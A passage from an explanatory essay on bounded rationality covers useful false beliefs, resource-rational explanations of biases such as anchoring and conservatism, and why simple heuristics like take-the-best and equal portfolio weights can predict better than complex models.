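A false belief can also be useful because of its effects on the believer. In 2009, the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett examined whether some false beliefs evolved because they were beneficial, rather than as side effects of limited minds. They rejected most candidates. For example, an animal that runs from every rustle needn't believe a predator is there, because running can be sensible at a credence of 5%. The candidates they found most plausible were positive illusions, which are unrealistically favourable beliefs about one's abilities, control over events and future.

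Any benefit from these beliefs comes from changing what happens, as with the children in Emily's garden, and not from saving thought. Suppose someone has a 30% chance of completing a project worth 10. If she believed her chance was 80%, she would work harder and her real chance would rise to 40%. The false belief would therefore raise the project's expected value to her by 1, from 3 to 4.

But she may use the same belief in other decisions. Suppose she can also invest in the project, gaining 20 if it succeeds and losing 20 if it fails. With a credence of 0.8, she expects the investment to gain her 12, so she makes it, but its expected value at the real chance of 0.4 is −4. The illusion therefore loses her 4 on the investment, which outweighs the 1 it gained her before. Whether it helps overall depends on every decision that the belief affects, just as the value of dropping a disease depended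 on all the cases the doctor would see.

Writers in the rationalist community, which grew up around the website LessWrong, have debated whether to adopt useful but inaccurate beliefs on purpose. In *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no one can make this choice rationally. To know whether a false belief would help, a person first needs an accurate view of her situation, including how much she would lose by being wrong. By then she knows the belief is false and can't just forget it. Nate Soares defended some deliberate self-deception in *Dark Arts of Rationality* (2014). He described keeping a motivating belief, such as "nothing is beyond my grasp", in a separate mental compartment while another part of him knew it was false.

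The compartment answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, because the accurate belief is still available for decisions like the investment. But the person has to maintain two beliefs and notice when to switch between them. She is most likely to fail to switch when she doesn't realise that a decision is risky, which is also when she most needs the accurate belief. If the compartment works perfectly, it is doubtful that she believes the motivating claim at all, since she may just be acting as if it were true.

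Someone could also learn that a kind of false belief is useful without knowing the truth about her own case. She might read that people who overestimate their chances tend to achieve more, but that is also evidence about her own chances. If she learns that people who are 80% confident succeed 40% of the time, and she has no reason to think she is different, her credence should fall to 40%. To stay 80% confident, she has to ignore that evidence.

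Evolution, a parent or a coach can give someone a useful illusion without her first knowing that it is false. But whoever gives it to her still has to predict all the decisions it will affect, and she can't correct the belief herself if her circumstances change. The doctor is in a better position because her simplification still leads her to the right treatment when she knows that she is leaving out the second disease, and why. She can put it back if a patient arrives for whom the second disease is the dangerous one.

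## Which biases follow from limited computation?

A bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard, such as the true answer or the laws of probability. For example, a doctor who leaves a disease out of her reasoning will underestimate its probability every time. Psychologists have reported dozens of biases in people who never deliberately simplified their reasoning, and many took these as signs that people are irrational. Some of these biases may instead result from using limited computation well.

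Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began the best-known research programme on the subject, usually called heuristics and biases, in the early 1970s. They explained biases as by-products of fast but fallible heuristics. With the availability heuristic, for example, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They tend to think, wrongly, that a word is more likely to begin with k than to have k as its third letter, because it is easier to search memory by first letter. In another study, participants estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel ended in "ing", and how many had n as their sixth letter. They gave higher estimates for the "ing" words, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has n as its sixth letter.

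Lieder and Griffiths object that psychologists have proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation. Lieder (2020) also rejects the usual view that anchoring and availability are evidence of irrationality. Under resource rationality, researchers instead start from a limit, such as the time a judgment takes, and derive the procedure that does best within it. If that procedure is biased, the size of the bias should change with the limit. Both sides agree that people take shortcuts that cause mistakes, but they disagree about whether the shortcuts are worth taking.

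### Anchoring

In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants whether the United Nations had more or fewer African members than the number on the wheel. They then asked for the exact number of members. Participants who had seen a low number guessed too low, and those who had seen a high number guessed too high. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from a number they have in mind, the anchor, and usually adjust it too little.

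Stopping early can be the best policy. Suppose an estimate starts 40 away from the right answer. Each adjustment halves the gap and costs 1, and each unit of error left at the end also costs 1:

| Adjustments | Error left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| 6 | 0.625 | 6.625 |

The agent should stop after five adjustments, with an error of 1.25 left. This error is always towards the anchor it started from, so it won't average out over many estimates from similar anchors.

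The agent can't know the exact gap, or she would correct it at once. She has to choose a number of adjustments that suits a typical problem, so her error grows with the gap. Five adjustments leave an error of 1.25 from a gap of 40 and 2.5 from a gap of 80. The best number also depends on the penalties for adjustments and for error. With a gap of 40 and a penalty of 4 per adjustment, she should stop after three, with an error of 5. If the penalty is 10 per unit of error and still 1 per adjustment, she should make eight, which leaves an error of about 0.16.

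*Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman) studies this trade-off between time and accuracy in the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method of approximate inference. The algorithm repeatedly proposes a change to its current guess and accepts or rejects it. Its early guesses depend heavily on where it started.

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested whether people respond to the costs in this way. Participants saw when a bus had left on ten earlier days and then predicted when a passenger would depart. Each prediction was worth up to 100 points. Depending on the condition, participants lost 10 points for each unit of error, 30 points for each second they took, both or neither. In the first experiment, with 24 people after exclusions, the researchers inferred each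 person's starting point from the pattern of errors. In the second, with 43 people, they supplied one by first asking whether the passenger would leave before or after a certain time. The table shows how much of the distance from the starting point to the actual departure time people covered:

| Penalty | Inferred starting point | Supplied starting point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Error only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
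| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

Penalties for error increased adjustment and penalties for time reduced it, as the theory predicts. High supplied anchors also led to predictions that were, on average, about two minutes later than those from low anchors.

It is harder to judge whether the size of the effect matches the model. When only time was penalized, participants had nothing to gain from adjusting, but they still covered a fifth to a quarter of the distance. When only errors were penalized, they covered about half. Some of that shortfall was unavoidable because no one could know exactly how late a particular bus would be. A perfect prediction also earned only one cent in the first experiment, so people may have cared more about finishing than about points. The experiments used only two levels of each penalty, so they can't show whether people adjust their effort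 gradually, as the model requires, or switch between a fast mode and a slow one.

The derivation also takes the starting point as given, so it explains why people stop before they reach the right answer but not why they would start from a number on a wheel of fortune. People in the bus experiment might have taken the supplied time as a hint, but a number from a wheel gives no information about the answer.

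### Overweighting extreme outcomes

An agent who decides by imagining a few outcomes can choose badly when a rare outcome matters a great deal. Suppose a bet gains 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.01. Its expected utility is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so she should refuse it. If she imagines five outcomes, each drawn according to these probabilities, then 95% of the time she won't imagine the loss and will accept the bet.

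Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu propose in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that people instead imagine outcomes in proportion to probability times importance. In the example, the gain has a weight of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and the loss has a weight of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the agent imagines the loss with probability 10/10.99, or about 0.91. If she accepts the bet only when most of the outcomes she imagines favour it, she chooses correctly 91% of the time with one sample and 98% of the time with three. The method works for any bet of this kind, because an imagined outcome is more likely than not to favour the bet exactly when the bet's expected utility is positive.

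The same agent will misjudge the bet's value. The model partly corrects for oversampling by weighting each imagined outcome in inverse proportion to its importance, but this correction needs several samples to work. With a single sample, there are no other outcomes to weigh it against, so an agent who imagines the loss values the bet at −1,000. She still makes the right choice, though her estimate is off by a factor of more than 100.

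The bias toward extreme outcomes is worth having because it reduces the variance of the agent's estimates. An estimate's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance, and with few samples an unbiased method can vary enormously. The agent would need almost 700,000 ordinary samples to have an even chance of thinking of a one-in-a-million disaster at least once. To minimise variance, the agent would have to weight each outcome by how far its utility is from the expected utility, which is what the agent is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues therefore replace the expected utility with the average result of similar past decisions, or with zero. They suggest that memory can do this weighting automatically if it stores extreme experiences more strongly.

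To test the model, they asked people how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. The 78 people who passed the attention checks overestimated murders by a factor of 159 but slightly underestimated how many people had headaches. The rank correlation between an event's average extremity and its relative overestimation was 0.46, but it was only 0.14 for individual judgments.

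People might overestimate the frequency of murder because it is rare rather than because it is extreme. Elliot Ludvig, Christopher Madan and Marcia Spetch controlled for rarity in gambling experiments by making extreme and moderate outcomes equally frequent. People still recalled the extreme outcomes more often, overestimated their frequency and gave them more weight in their choices. Those with a stronger memory bias also overweighted the extremes more.

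### Conservatism and the conjunction fallacy

People tend to avoid probabilities near 0 and 1, a bias known as conservatism. They also sometimes commit the conjunction fallacy, judging a conjunction such as "icy and frosty" to be more probable than one of its parts. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) derives both biases from people's reliance on a small number of samples.

Suppose someone wants to know how likely she is to knock a coconut off a stand at a fair. She recalls one throw, which succeeded. The success rate in her sample is 100%, but she would be silly to be certain of succeeding again. A Bayesian would combine the sample with a prior over possible success rates. With a symmetric beta prior, this is the same as adding b imaginary successes and b imaginary failures to the sample. If b = 1, which treats every success rate as equally likely beforehand, her estimate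 is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 2/3.

For an event to which her mind assigns an underlying probability p, the average estimate from N samples is

(Np + b)/(N + 2b)

This is closer to one half than p is, unless p is one half. With b = 1 and 20 samples, the average estimate is about 0.91 for an event of probability 0.95 and 0.10 for one of probability 0.06. The estimates are biased, but they are more accurate than raw frequencies if the prior is right. When all success rates are equally likely, the average squared error with one sample is 0.167 for the raw frequency and 0.056 for the adjusted estimate. With 20 samples the errors are 0.0083 and 0.0076, so the adjustment makes little difference.

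To judge a conjunction, the person has to check two things in each imagined case, so Zhu and colleagues assume that she gets through fewer cases in the same time. If she draws only five for a conjunction of probability 0.05, her average estimate is 1.25/7, or about 0.18. She then rates the conjunction as more probable than an event of probability 0.06 that includes it, to which she gave 0.10. The model also predicts that the fallacy should be rare when the event that includes the conjunction is much more probable. For example, an event of probability 0.5 still gets an average estimate of 0.5, which is well above 0.18. Experimenters have found cases where people commit the fallacy less often than chance would predict, which is a problem for a rival theory that people average the probabilities of the parts.

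Another rival, the "probability theory plus noise" model of Fintan Costello and Paul Watts, assumes that people count remembered cases but misread each one with probability d, and make no rational adjustment. Their average estimate is then (1 − 2d)p + d, which is the same formula if d = b/(N + 2b). An average estimate of 0.10 for an event of probability 0.06 could therefore come from people using a sensible prior and 20 samples, or from people misreading one remembered case in 22.

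The two models differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost given ice. In the first of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, 59 students judged the probabilities of English weather, including the closely related pairs "icy" and "frosty", and "normal" and "typical". The researchers combined the judgments in eight ways that should give zero on average under the noise model. Seven of the eight differed from zero in the direction that the Bayesian sampler predicts. The sampler was the best model of the average answers for 40 of the 59 students, and for 52 of 84 in a second experiment with less closely related weather. Comparisons of the full spread of answers favoured the sampler if people draw at most 17 samples, but in the second experiment they favoured the noise model once 24 or more were possible.

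Using the same prior for single events and conjunctions amounts to holding inconsistent beliefs. Zhu and colleagues describe another prior that would make the average judgments coherent with little extra calculation. They suggest that people may not use it because everyday questions are ambiguous. For example, it may be unclear whether the coconut has to stay in one piece. This is plausible, but it means that limited sampling better explains why people hedge their estimates than why they hedge incoherently.

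### Costly attention

People sometimes don't use information even when it is free. Someone may keep spending as before while her bank balance falls, even though she could check it with one click. In 2003 the economist Christopher Sims explained such behaviour by treating attention as a limited resource that people use where it does most good, a theory known as rational inattention. The usual version measures attention by how much it reduces uncertainty, in the units of information theory, and subtracts λ from the agent's expected payoff for each unit.

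Suppose one of two savings accounts is worth 2 more than the other, and either is equally likely to be the better one. If the agent studies them enough to choose correctly with probability q, her payoff above that of the worse account, after paying for attention, is

2q − λ[ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)]

The bracket is the reduction in her uncertainty. It is zero at q = 0.5, where she knows nothing, and ln 2 at q = 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(q/(1 − q)) = 2/λ, so

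q = e^(2/λ) / (e^(2/λ) + 1)

She chooses correctly 88% of the time at λ = 1 and 62% of the time at λ = 4. Her choices look random, although she is making the best use of her attention.

In 2015 the economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay gave the general formula. If the options have true values v₁, v₂ and so on, the probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = πᵢ e^(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ πⱼ e^(vⱼ/λ)

where πᵢ is how often the agent would choose option i on average, over all the values she thinks possible. This term makes her favour options that looked good before she paid any attention. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.8 that her present account is the better one. At λ = 1, the solution has π = 0.89 for that account. She stays 98% of the time if it really is better, and switches only 47% of the time if it isn't. Once λ is above about 1.44, she never looks and never switches. Lieder and Griffiths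 note that the theory can explain both the inertia and the abruptness of people's reactions to financial news.

It can also explain why adding an option sometimes makes people choose an existing one more often. Suppose that cash is worth 5, and that shares are worth 8 if a certain law passes and 0 if it doesn't. The law has a 20% chance of passing, and finding out whether it will pass takes attention worth 1. An agent who found out would gain only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average, so she takes the cash and never buys the shares. Now add a bond that is worth 10 if the law fails and loses 40 if it passes. Finding out is now worthwhile, because she can buy the shares if the law will pass and the bond if it won't, which pays 9.6 on average. She therefore buys the shares 20% of the time.

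In these models, agents incur a penalty for taking in information but not for computation. Working out the best way to spread attention would be harder than choosing an account. People also ignore some facts completely instead of learning a little about everything. In Xavier Gabaix's 2014 model, agents can do the same, selecting which variables to attend to based on how much each one varies, how much it affects the choice and the size of the penalty for attention.

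### Small-stakes risk aversion

Many people turn down an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110. Expected utility theory can explain this only by assuming that extra money is worth less to them the more they have. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that this explanation is implausible, because it implies that someone who rejects the bet at every level of wealth must also reject an even chance of losing 1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

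Khaw, Li and Woodford, in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, trace such caution to an imprecise sense of the amounts, much like our imprecise sense of brightness or length. Suppose the mind registers the logarithm of an amount with a random error of variance ν², and the logarithms of the amounts a person usually meets have variance σ². The best estimate is then a weighted average of what the mind registers and what is typical. The weight on the registered value is

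β = σ²/(σ² + ν²)

This is below 1, so when an amount doubles, the typical estimate rises only by a factor of 2^β. An agent choosing between C for certain and X with probability p will be equally likely to choose either when

X/C = (1/p)^(1/β)

If the error has a quarter of the variance of the amounts, β is 0.8. For p = 0.5, the ratio is 2^1.25, or about 2.38. She therefore wants an even chance of 23.80 before she will give up a certain 10, although an even chance of 20 has the same expected value and her utilities include no dislike of risk. The noise also explains why people choose differently when they face the same bet twice.

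*Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) reports a follow-up experiment that asked people how much they would pay for lotteries. For a given probability of winning, the logarithm of the price rose linearly with the logarithm of the prize, as a model with logarithmic coding and a constant β predicts. But noisy coding explains intuitive judgments better than careful ones. If someone multiplies 0.5 by 23 on paper, gets 11.50, and still prefers a certain 10, a noisy sense of the amounts doesn't explain her choice.

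### Can any bias be made to look optimal?

Each of these derivations includes a quantity that no one observes directly, such as the penalty for an adjustment, the number of samples or the penalty for using attention. In the anchoring example, stopping after two adjustments is optimal if the penalty for each is between 5 and 10, and making none is optimal if it is more than 20. A researcher who chose the penalty after seeing what people do could justify any stopping point, as with programs A, B and C earlier.

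The theorist can also choose which limit to assume. If people give too little weight to the probabilities an experimenter gives them, they may be making the best use of a distorted sense of those probabilities, or they may understand the probabilities well and use them badly. Both explanations can fit the same choices. In a commentary on resource-rational analysis, Bates, Sims and Jacobs complain that it "fails to constrain what counts as a constraint".

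The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus go further in another commentary on Lieder and Griffiths. They argue that if the limits can include everything about how the brain works, the claim that people do their best within them is empty, and that if the limits are more specific, counterexamples are common. Parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords, and hundreds of people have died while taking selfies. Mnemonic techniques let ordinary people remember far more than they usually do, so ordinary forgetting can't be inevitable given how the brain is built.

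Lieder and Griffiths reply that they use optimality to find models, not to prove people rational. Infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour, so they narrow the search by asking which would work best under plausible limits. If the resulting model predicts badly, the researcher revises the assumed limits and tries again. She may stop with a model that still fits badly if she has made a reasonable attempt to get the limits right. They add that a single blunder proves little, because a good mechanism only has to work well on average over the situations it is adapted to. For example, memory may be better suited to faces and routes than to ten-digit numbers because faces and routes mattered more during human evolution.

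This is a convincing defence of the method, but if researchers keep revising the limits until an optimal model fits, the fit is no evidence that people are using their resources well. The appeal to human evolution gives researchers another assumption to choose, since we know little about which problems our ancestors faced and how often.

Evidence can still count against a particular model if the model predicts the direction of a change. For example, if people had adjusted more when they were penalized for slowness, that would have been evidence against the anchoring model.

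In the Bayesian sampler, the number of samples affects both the bias of people's judgments and how much those judgments vary when they answer the same question again. With b = 1 and an event of probability 0.5, the standard deviation of repeated answers should be about 0.10 for 20 samples and 0.16 for five. If the variation in someone's answers suggests 20 samples, but she rates events of probability 0.06 at 0.19 on average, which would require about five, the model is wrong about her. *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* develops a method for estimating sample size from this variation. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) extends the sampling approach to choices, confidence and response times, so it can be tested against more kinds of data.

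The idea that people code amounts noisily can be tested in a similar way. If the same noise makes people both cautious and inconsistent, then among people used to similar amounts, the least consistent should also be the most cautious. If caution and inconsistency were unrelated, we would need another explanation for the caution.

### Biases with other causes

Some biases don't vary with the time and effort that thinking takes in the way these models require. When people spend too long choosing between options of nearly equal value, as in the experiments described earlier, they can't be doing it to save thought. Foreseeable disasters are also hard to explain this way. It takes very little thinking to see that posing on a cliff edge is dangerous, and the person's life is at stake. Other errors come from having too little data, which more computation can't supply, or from misunderstanding the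 question. In the weather experiment, some people may have heard "icy or frosty" as two names for one thing.

Whether confirmation bias is rational can depend on how it is defined. Joseph Austerweil and Griffiths defined it as a tendency to test outcomes that one's current theory predicts, and showed that this is the best strategy for testing certain kinds of causal law. Davis and Marcus point out that the term usually covers much more, including how people interpret and remember evidence. For example, someone who thinks the moon landings were faked may notice and remember whatever supports her view and forget the rest, which Austerweil and Griffiths's result about choosing tests doesn't justify.

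Evidence against a belief can strengthen it. In 1956 the psychologist Leon Festinger and his colleagues described a group who expected the world to end on a certain date and became more committed when it didn't. Several researchers have shown that an ideal Bayesian with unusual background beliefs could respond the same way. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 that the Moon landings were faked. She thinks NASA would release new photographs with probability 0.9 if it had faked the landings and 0.5 if it hadn't. When the photographs appear, her credence rises to 0.72/0.82, or about 0.88. Her calculation is correct, and more time to think wouldn't change the result unless it led her to question her assumptions about NASA.

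## When do simple rules predict better than complex ones?

The biases in the last section come from saving time and effort, so an agent with unlimited time and computing power would have no reason to accept them. But she could still be short of data, and when data are scarce, a biased rule that ignores most of her observations can predict better than a method that uses all of them.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that using less information, computation and time can make a judgment more accurate. They reject the common view that people who use heuristics give up accuracy to save effort.

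### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose someone starts a new job and wants to predict how long her drive to work will take. The drive takes 33 minutes on average, although she doesn't know this, and the day-to-day variance is 36. The estimate on a map is 30 minutes. She could always predict 30, or predict the average of her drives so far.

Let y be the length of the next drive, f the true average and ŷ her prediction. Over all the sets of past drives she might have had, her expected squared error is

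E[(y − ŷ)²] = (E[ŷ] − f)² + Var(ŷ) + σ²

The first term is the squared bias, where the bias is the average error of her predictions. The second is the variance, which measures how much her prediction depends on the drives she happened to observe. The third is the noise, the day-to-day variation that no rule can remove.

Always predicting 30 has a bias of −3 and no variance. The average of n past drives has no bias and a variance of 36/n:

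| Drives observed | Error if she always predicts 30 | Error if she predicts the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 + 0 + 36 = 45 | 0 + 18 + 36 = 54 |
| 4 | 9 + 0 + 36 = 45 | 0 + 9 + 36 = 45 |
| 9 | 9 + 0 + 36 = 45 | 0 + 4 + 36 = 40 |

After two drives, she does better to ignore both and trust the map, but after nine she should use their average. A faster computer would make no difference, because it would calculate the same average.

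### Take-the-best and tallying

Researchers have mostly tested this idea on choices between two options. Unlike satisficing, which limits the search for options, the rules they study limit how much information an agent uses about options she already has. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, give the example of predicting which of two American cities has more homeless people per million inhabitants. Each piece of information, or cue, is coded 1 if it suggests a higher rate and 0 if it suggests a lower one:

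| Cue | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Few vacant homes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm climate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Homeless per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |

Take-the-best starts by ranking the cues by validity. To find a cue's validity, we take all the known pairs of cities in which one city has a 1 and the other a 0, and count how often the cue points to the right city (R) and the wrong one (W):

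v = R/(R + W)

The table lists the cues in order of validity, starting with rent control at 0.90. The agent checks them in that order until she finds one on which the two cities differ, then chooses the city with the 1. If no cue separates the cities, she guesses. Neither Chicago nor New Orleans has rent control, so she looks at vacant homes and correctly chooses Chicago. New York has rent control and Chicago doesn't, so she stops at the first cue and wrongly chooses New York.

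Tallying gives every cue the same weight. The agent counts each city's 1s and chooses the city with more, guessing if they tie. The four cities' totals are 6, 4, 5 and 3. The two rules make the same choice for all six pairs of these cities and get five right.

The usual statistical alternative is multiple regression, which gives each cue its own weight. It sets the weights so that the weighted sums fit the known data as closely as possible, and it accounts for overlap between cues.

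### Fit and prediction

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared these methods on 20 problems, including house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates. For the homelessness problem, they drew half of 50 cities at random, used them to set up each method, and then tested it on the other half. Todd and Gigerenzer, in *Simple heuristics*, report the averages over all 20 problems:

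| Method | Cues used | Correct on known data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| One cue at a time, in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the known data best, but lost nine points on new data, while take-the-best lost four. Regression had overfitted, meaning that some of the pattern it found in the known data was due to chance and didn't recur. Memorising the outcome for every combination of cues would give the highest possible score on the known data, 85%, but this method can't make a prediction for a new city with an unfamiliar combination.

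Take-the-best also ignores overlap between cues when it ranks them. For a problem about the populations of German cities, researchers tried all 362,880 possible orders of nine cues and picked the one that worked best on half of the cities. That order predicted the other half less well than the simple order by validity.

The bias-variance formula explains these results only loosely, because it applies to squared error and these tests count right and wrong answers. A badly wrong estimate still counts as correct if it picks the right city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that under this kind of scoring, bias and variance combine by multiplication instead of addition.

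Regression was also a fairly weak benchmark. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that a Bayesian network, which estimated the dependencies between cues and needed days of computing time, beat take-the-best on new data by up to three percentage points on average. The amount of data also matters. Parpart, Jones and Love's *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* reanalysed the house price problem, which has 22 houses and so 231 possible pairs. Take-the-best did better than regression after learning from 20 pairs and worse after 100. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) likewise say that take-the-best's advantage over more sophisticated methods is clearest in small samples.

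### Dividing money equally

Equal weights also do surprisingly well in investment. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to calculate the best portfolio for someone who cares only about the average and variance of her returns. But the calculation needs each asset's expected return and its covariances with the others, which an investor has to estimate from past prices.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 versions of portfolio optimisation on seven datasets. None was consistently better than dividing the money equally among the assets. One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. In a 2006 draft of the study, titled *1/N*, the basic optimised portfolio of American industry sectors had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 on the data used to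 calculate it. On new data its ratio was 0.08, compared with 0.19 for equal division.

The draft also shows how a small error can ruin the calculation. Suppose two assets both have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor wrongly estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the formula puts 635% of her money in the first asset and −535% in the second, which means she bets against it. Equal division doesn't use the estimates, so this error can't affect it.

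DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that an optimised portfolio of 25 assets would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to do better than equal division, and one of 50 assets about 6,000 months (500 years). Investors typically use five or ten years of data. Optimising is more likely to do better when there are few assets, a long record, and a large gap between the true best portfolio and an equal one.

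In *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (2024), Gelmini and Uberti repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. Again no strategy beat equal division on every dataset and measure, but more strategies than before beat it on some. In a dataset of 24 assets, the basic optimised portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, compared with 0.19 for equal division. But the risk-free return that the investor would find equally attractive was lower for the optimised portfolio, at 0.34% a month compared with 0.80%. In *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026), most of the optimised portfolios beat equal division in two recent periods, but these lasted only six months and about two and a half years.

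### Matching the rule to the environment

Neither take-the-best nor regression is better in every environment. Todd and Gigerenzer call a heuristic ecologically rational "to the degree that it is adapted to the structure of an environment". By this standard, we can't call a rule rational or irrational without specifying the environment in which someone is using it.

Suppose the correct weights for four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than the sum of those after it, so the later cues combined can never outweigh an earlier one. Take-the-best then makes the same choices as the correctly weighted sum, and no other weighted sum can do better. Gigerenzer and colleagues found this pattern in four of the 20 problems. If the weights were 4, 3 and 3 instead, the second and third cues together would outweigh the first, and take-the-best would choose wrongly when those two cues both favored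 the other option.

The number of cues also matters. Telling N objects apart takes at least log₂ N yes-or-no cues, so three cues can distinguish at most eight objects. When there are at most log₂ N cues and fewer than 1,000 objects, take-the-best is more accurate than tallying in most possible environments. Tallying does better when there are many cues, because their errors can cancel out. If seven independent cues each point to the right option 70% of the time, the majority is right 87% of the time. But if all seven are copies of one cue, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

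*When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) shows that equal weights minimise the variance of a combination when the sum of an item's covariances with all the items, including itself, is the same for every item. Many of the real datasets in the paper come close to meeting this condition.

An agent still has to work out which environment she is in. In an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto, participants used six cues to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy. In one group, the feedback matched take-the-best about 90% of the time, and in the other it matched a weighted sum of the cues equally often. Choices that fitted take-the-best became more common in the first group and less common in the second. People can learn which rule to use, but this also takes data, and simple rules are most useful when data are scarce.

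Ignorance can be a cue. People hear about large cities more than small ones, so someone who recognises only one of two cities can sensibly guess that the one she recognises is larger. Suppose this guess is right 80% of the time. When she recognises both cities, she uses what she knows about them and is right 60% of the time, and when she recognises neither, she guesses at random. If she recognises half of a long list of cities, she recognises exactly one city in about half of the pairs, both in a quarter and neither in a quarter. Her score is 0.5 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% + 0.25 × 50% = 67.5%. If she learns to recognise every city, her score falls to 60%, but only because she has lost track of which cities she had already heard of. If she remembered, she could still score at least 67.5%.

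### Heuristics as extreme priors

The driver doesn't have to choose between the map and her own experience. She could give the average of her drives a weight of w and the map's estimate a weight of 1 − w. After two drives, her expected squared error, leaving out the noise, would be

9(1 − w)² + 18w²

This is 9 if she uses only the map and 18 if she uses only her drives. It is lowest at w = 1/3, where it is 6.

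A Bayesian would choose the weight by asking how far true averages tend to be from the map's estimates. If these differences and the daily variation are both normally distributed, and the differences have a mean of zero and a variance of τ², the right weight after n drives is

w = τ²/(τ² + 36/n)

With τ² = 9 and two drives, this is 1/3. As τ² approaches zero, her prior becomes infinitely strong and she ignores her drives, whereas she ignores the map as τ² grows without limit.

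Parpart and colleagues prove that tallying and take-the-best are extreme cases of the same kind. Their starting point is ridge regression, which chooses weights to minimise

(sum of squared errors) + θ × (sum of squared weights)

At θ = 0, this is ordinary regression. Increasing θ is equivalent to strengthening a prior belief that the weights are close to zero. If the agent also knows which way each cue points, a stronger prior shrinks all the weights and makes them more equal. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect a choice between two options, so in the limit the agent makes the same choices as tallying. Take-the-best requires a different prior, one that suppresses the overlap between cues, and the agent must then follow only the strongest cue.

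They tested the whole range of priors on the same 20 problems. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best in every one, whatever the size of the training sample. When they gave both methods the direction of each cue, even ordinary regression did better than tallying. They conclude that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best policy, and that heuristics do well because they approximate a good prior.

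The result is strong evidence that a better method usually exists, but the best prior was identified by its accuracy on new data, and an agent has to choose a prior before seeing such data. If the driver set τ² at 144, she would give her two drives a weight of 8/9, and her error would be 14.3, worse than using only the map. Still, any weight between 0 and 2/3 would beat both the map and the average, so her prior needn't be exactly right.

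Equal division has a similar interpretation. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites a proof that a cautious optimiser's portfolio approaches equal shares as her uncertainty about the market grows without limit. It also cites a result that the best mixture of equal division and an optimised portfolio can beat both. The gain may be small in practice. One such mixture in the 2006 draft had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal division on four of six datasets, but the difference was statistically significant on only one.

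### Models that fit the data exactly

Large neural networks seem to contradict the case for simplicity. They can have enough adjustable weights to fit their training data perfectly, including the noise, and still predict new data well. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the typical pattern, called double descent. As a model gets larger, its error on new data first falls and then rises, in line with the usual trade-off. Once the model is large enough to fit the training data exactly, the error falls again.

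The decomposition still holds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that variance can be enormous when a model is only just able to fit the data, then fall as more solutions fit, provided that training selects a good one. Suppose two cues are both 1 and the outcome is 2. Weights of 1 and 1 fit this perfectly, and so do weights of 101 and −99. If the first cue is 1.1 next time and the second is still 1, the first pair of weights predicts 2.1 and the second predicts 12.1. A method that picks the smallest weights that fit will choose 1 and 1, the same weights that tallying uses.

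For a simple linear model with p weights and n data points, where γ = p/n is above 1, the error beyond the noise is approximately

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1)

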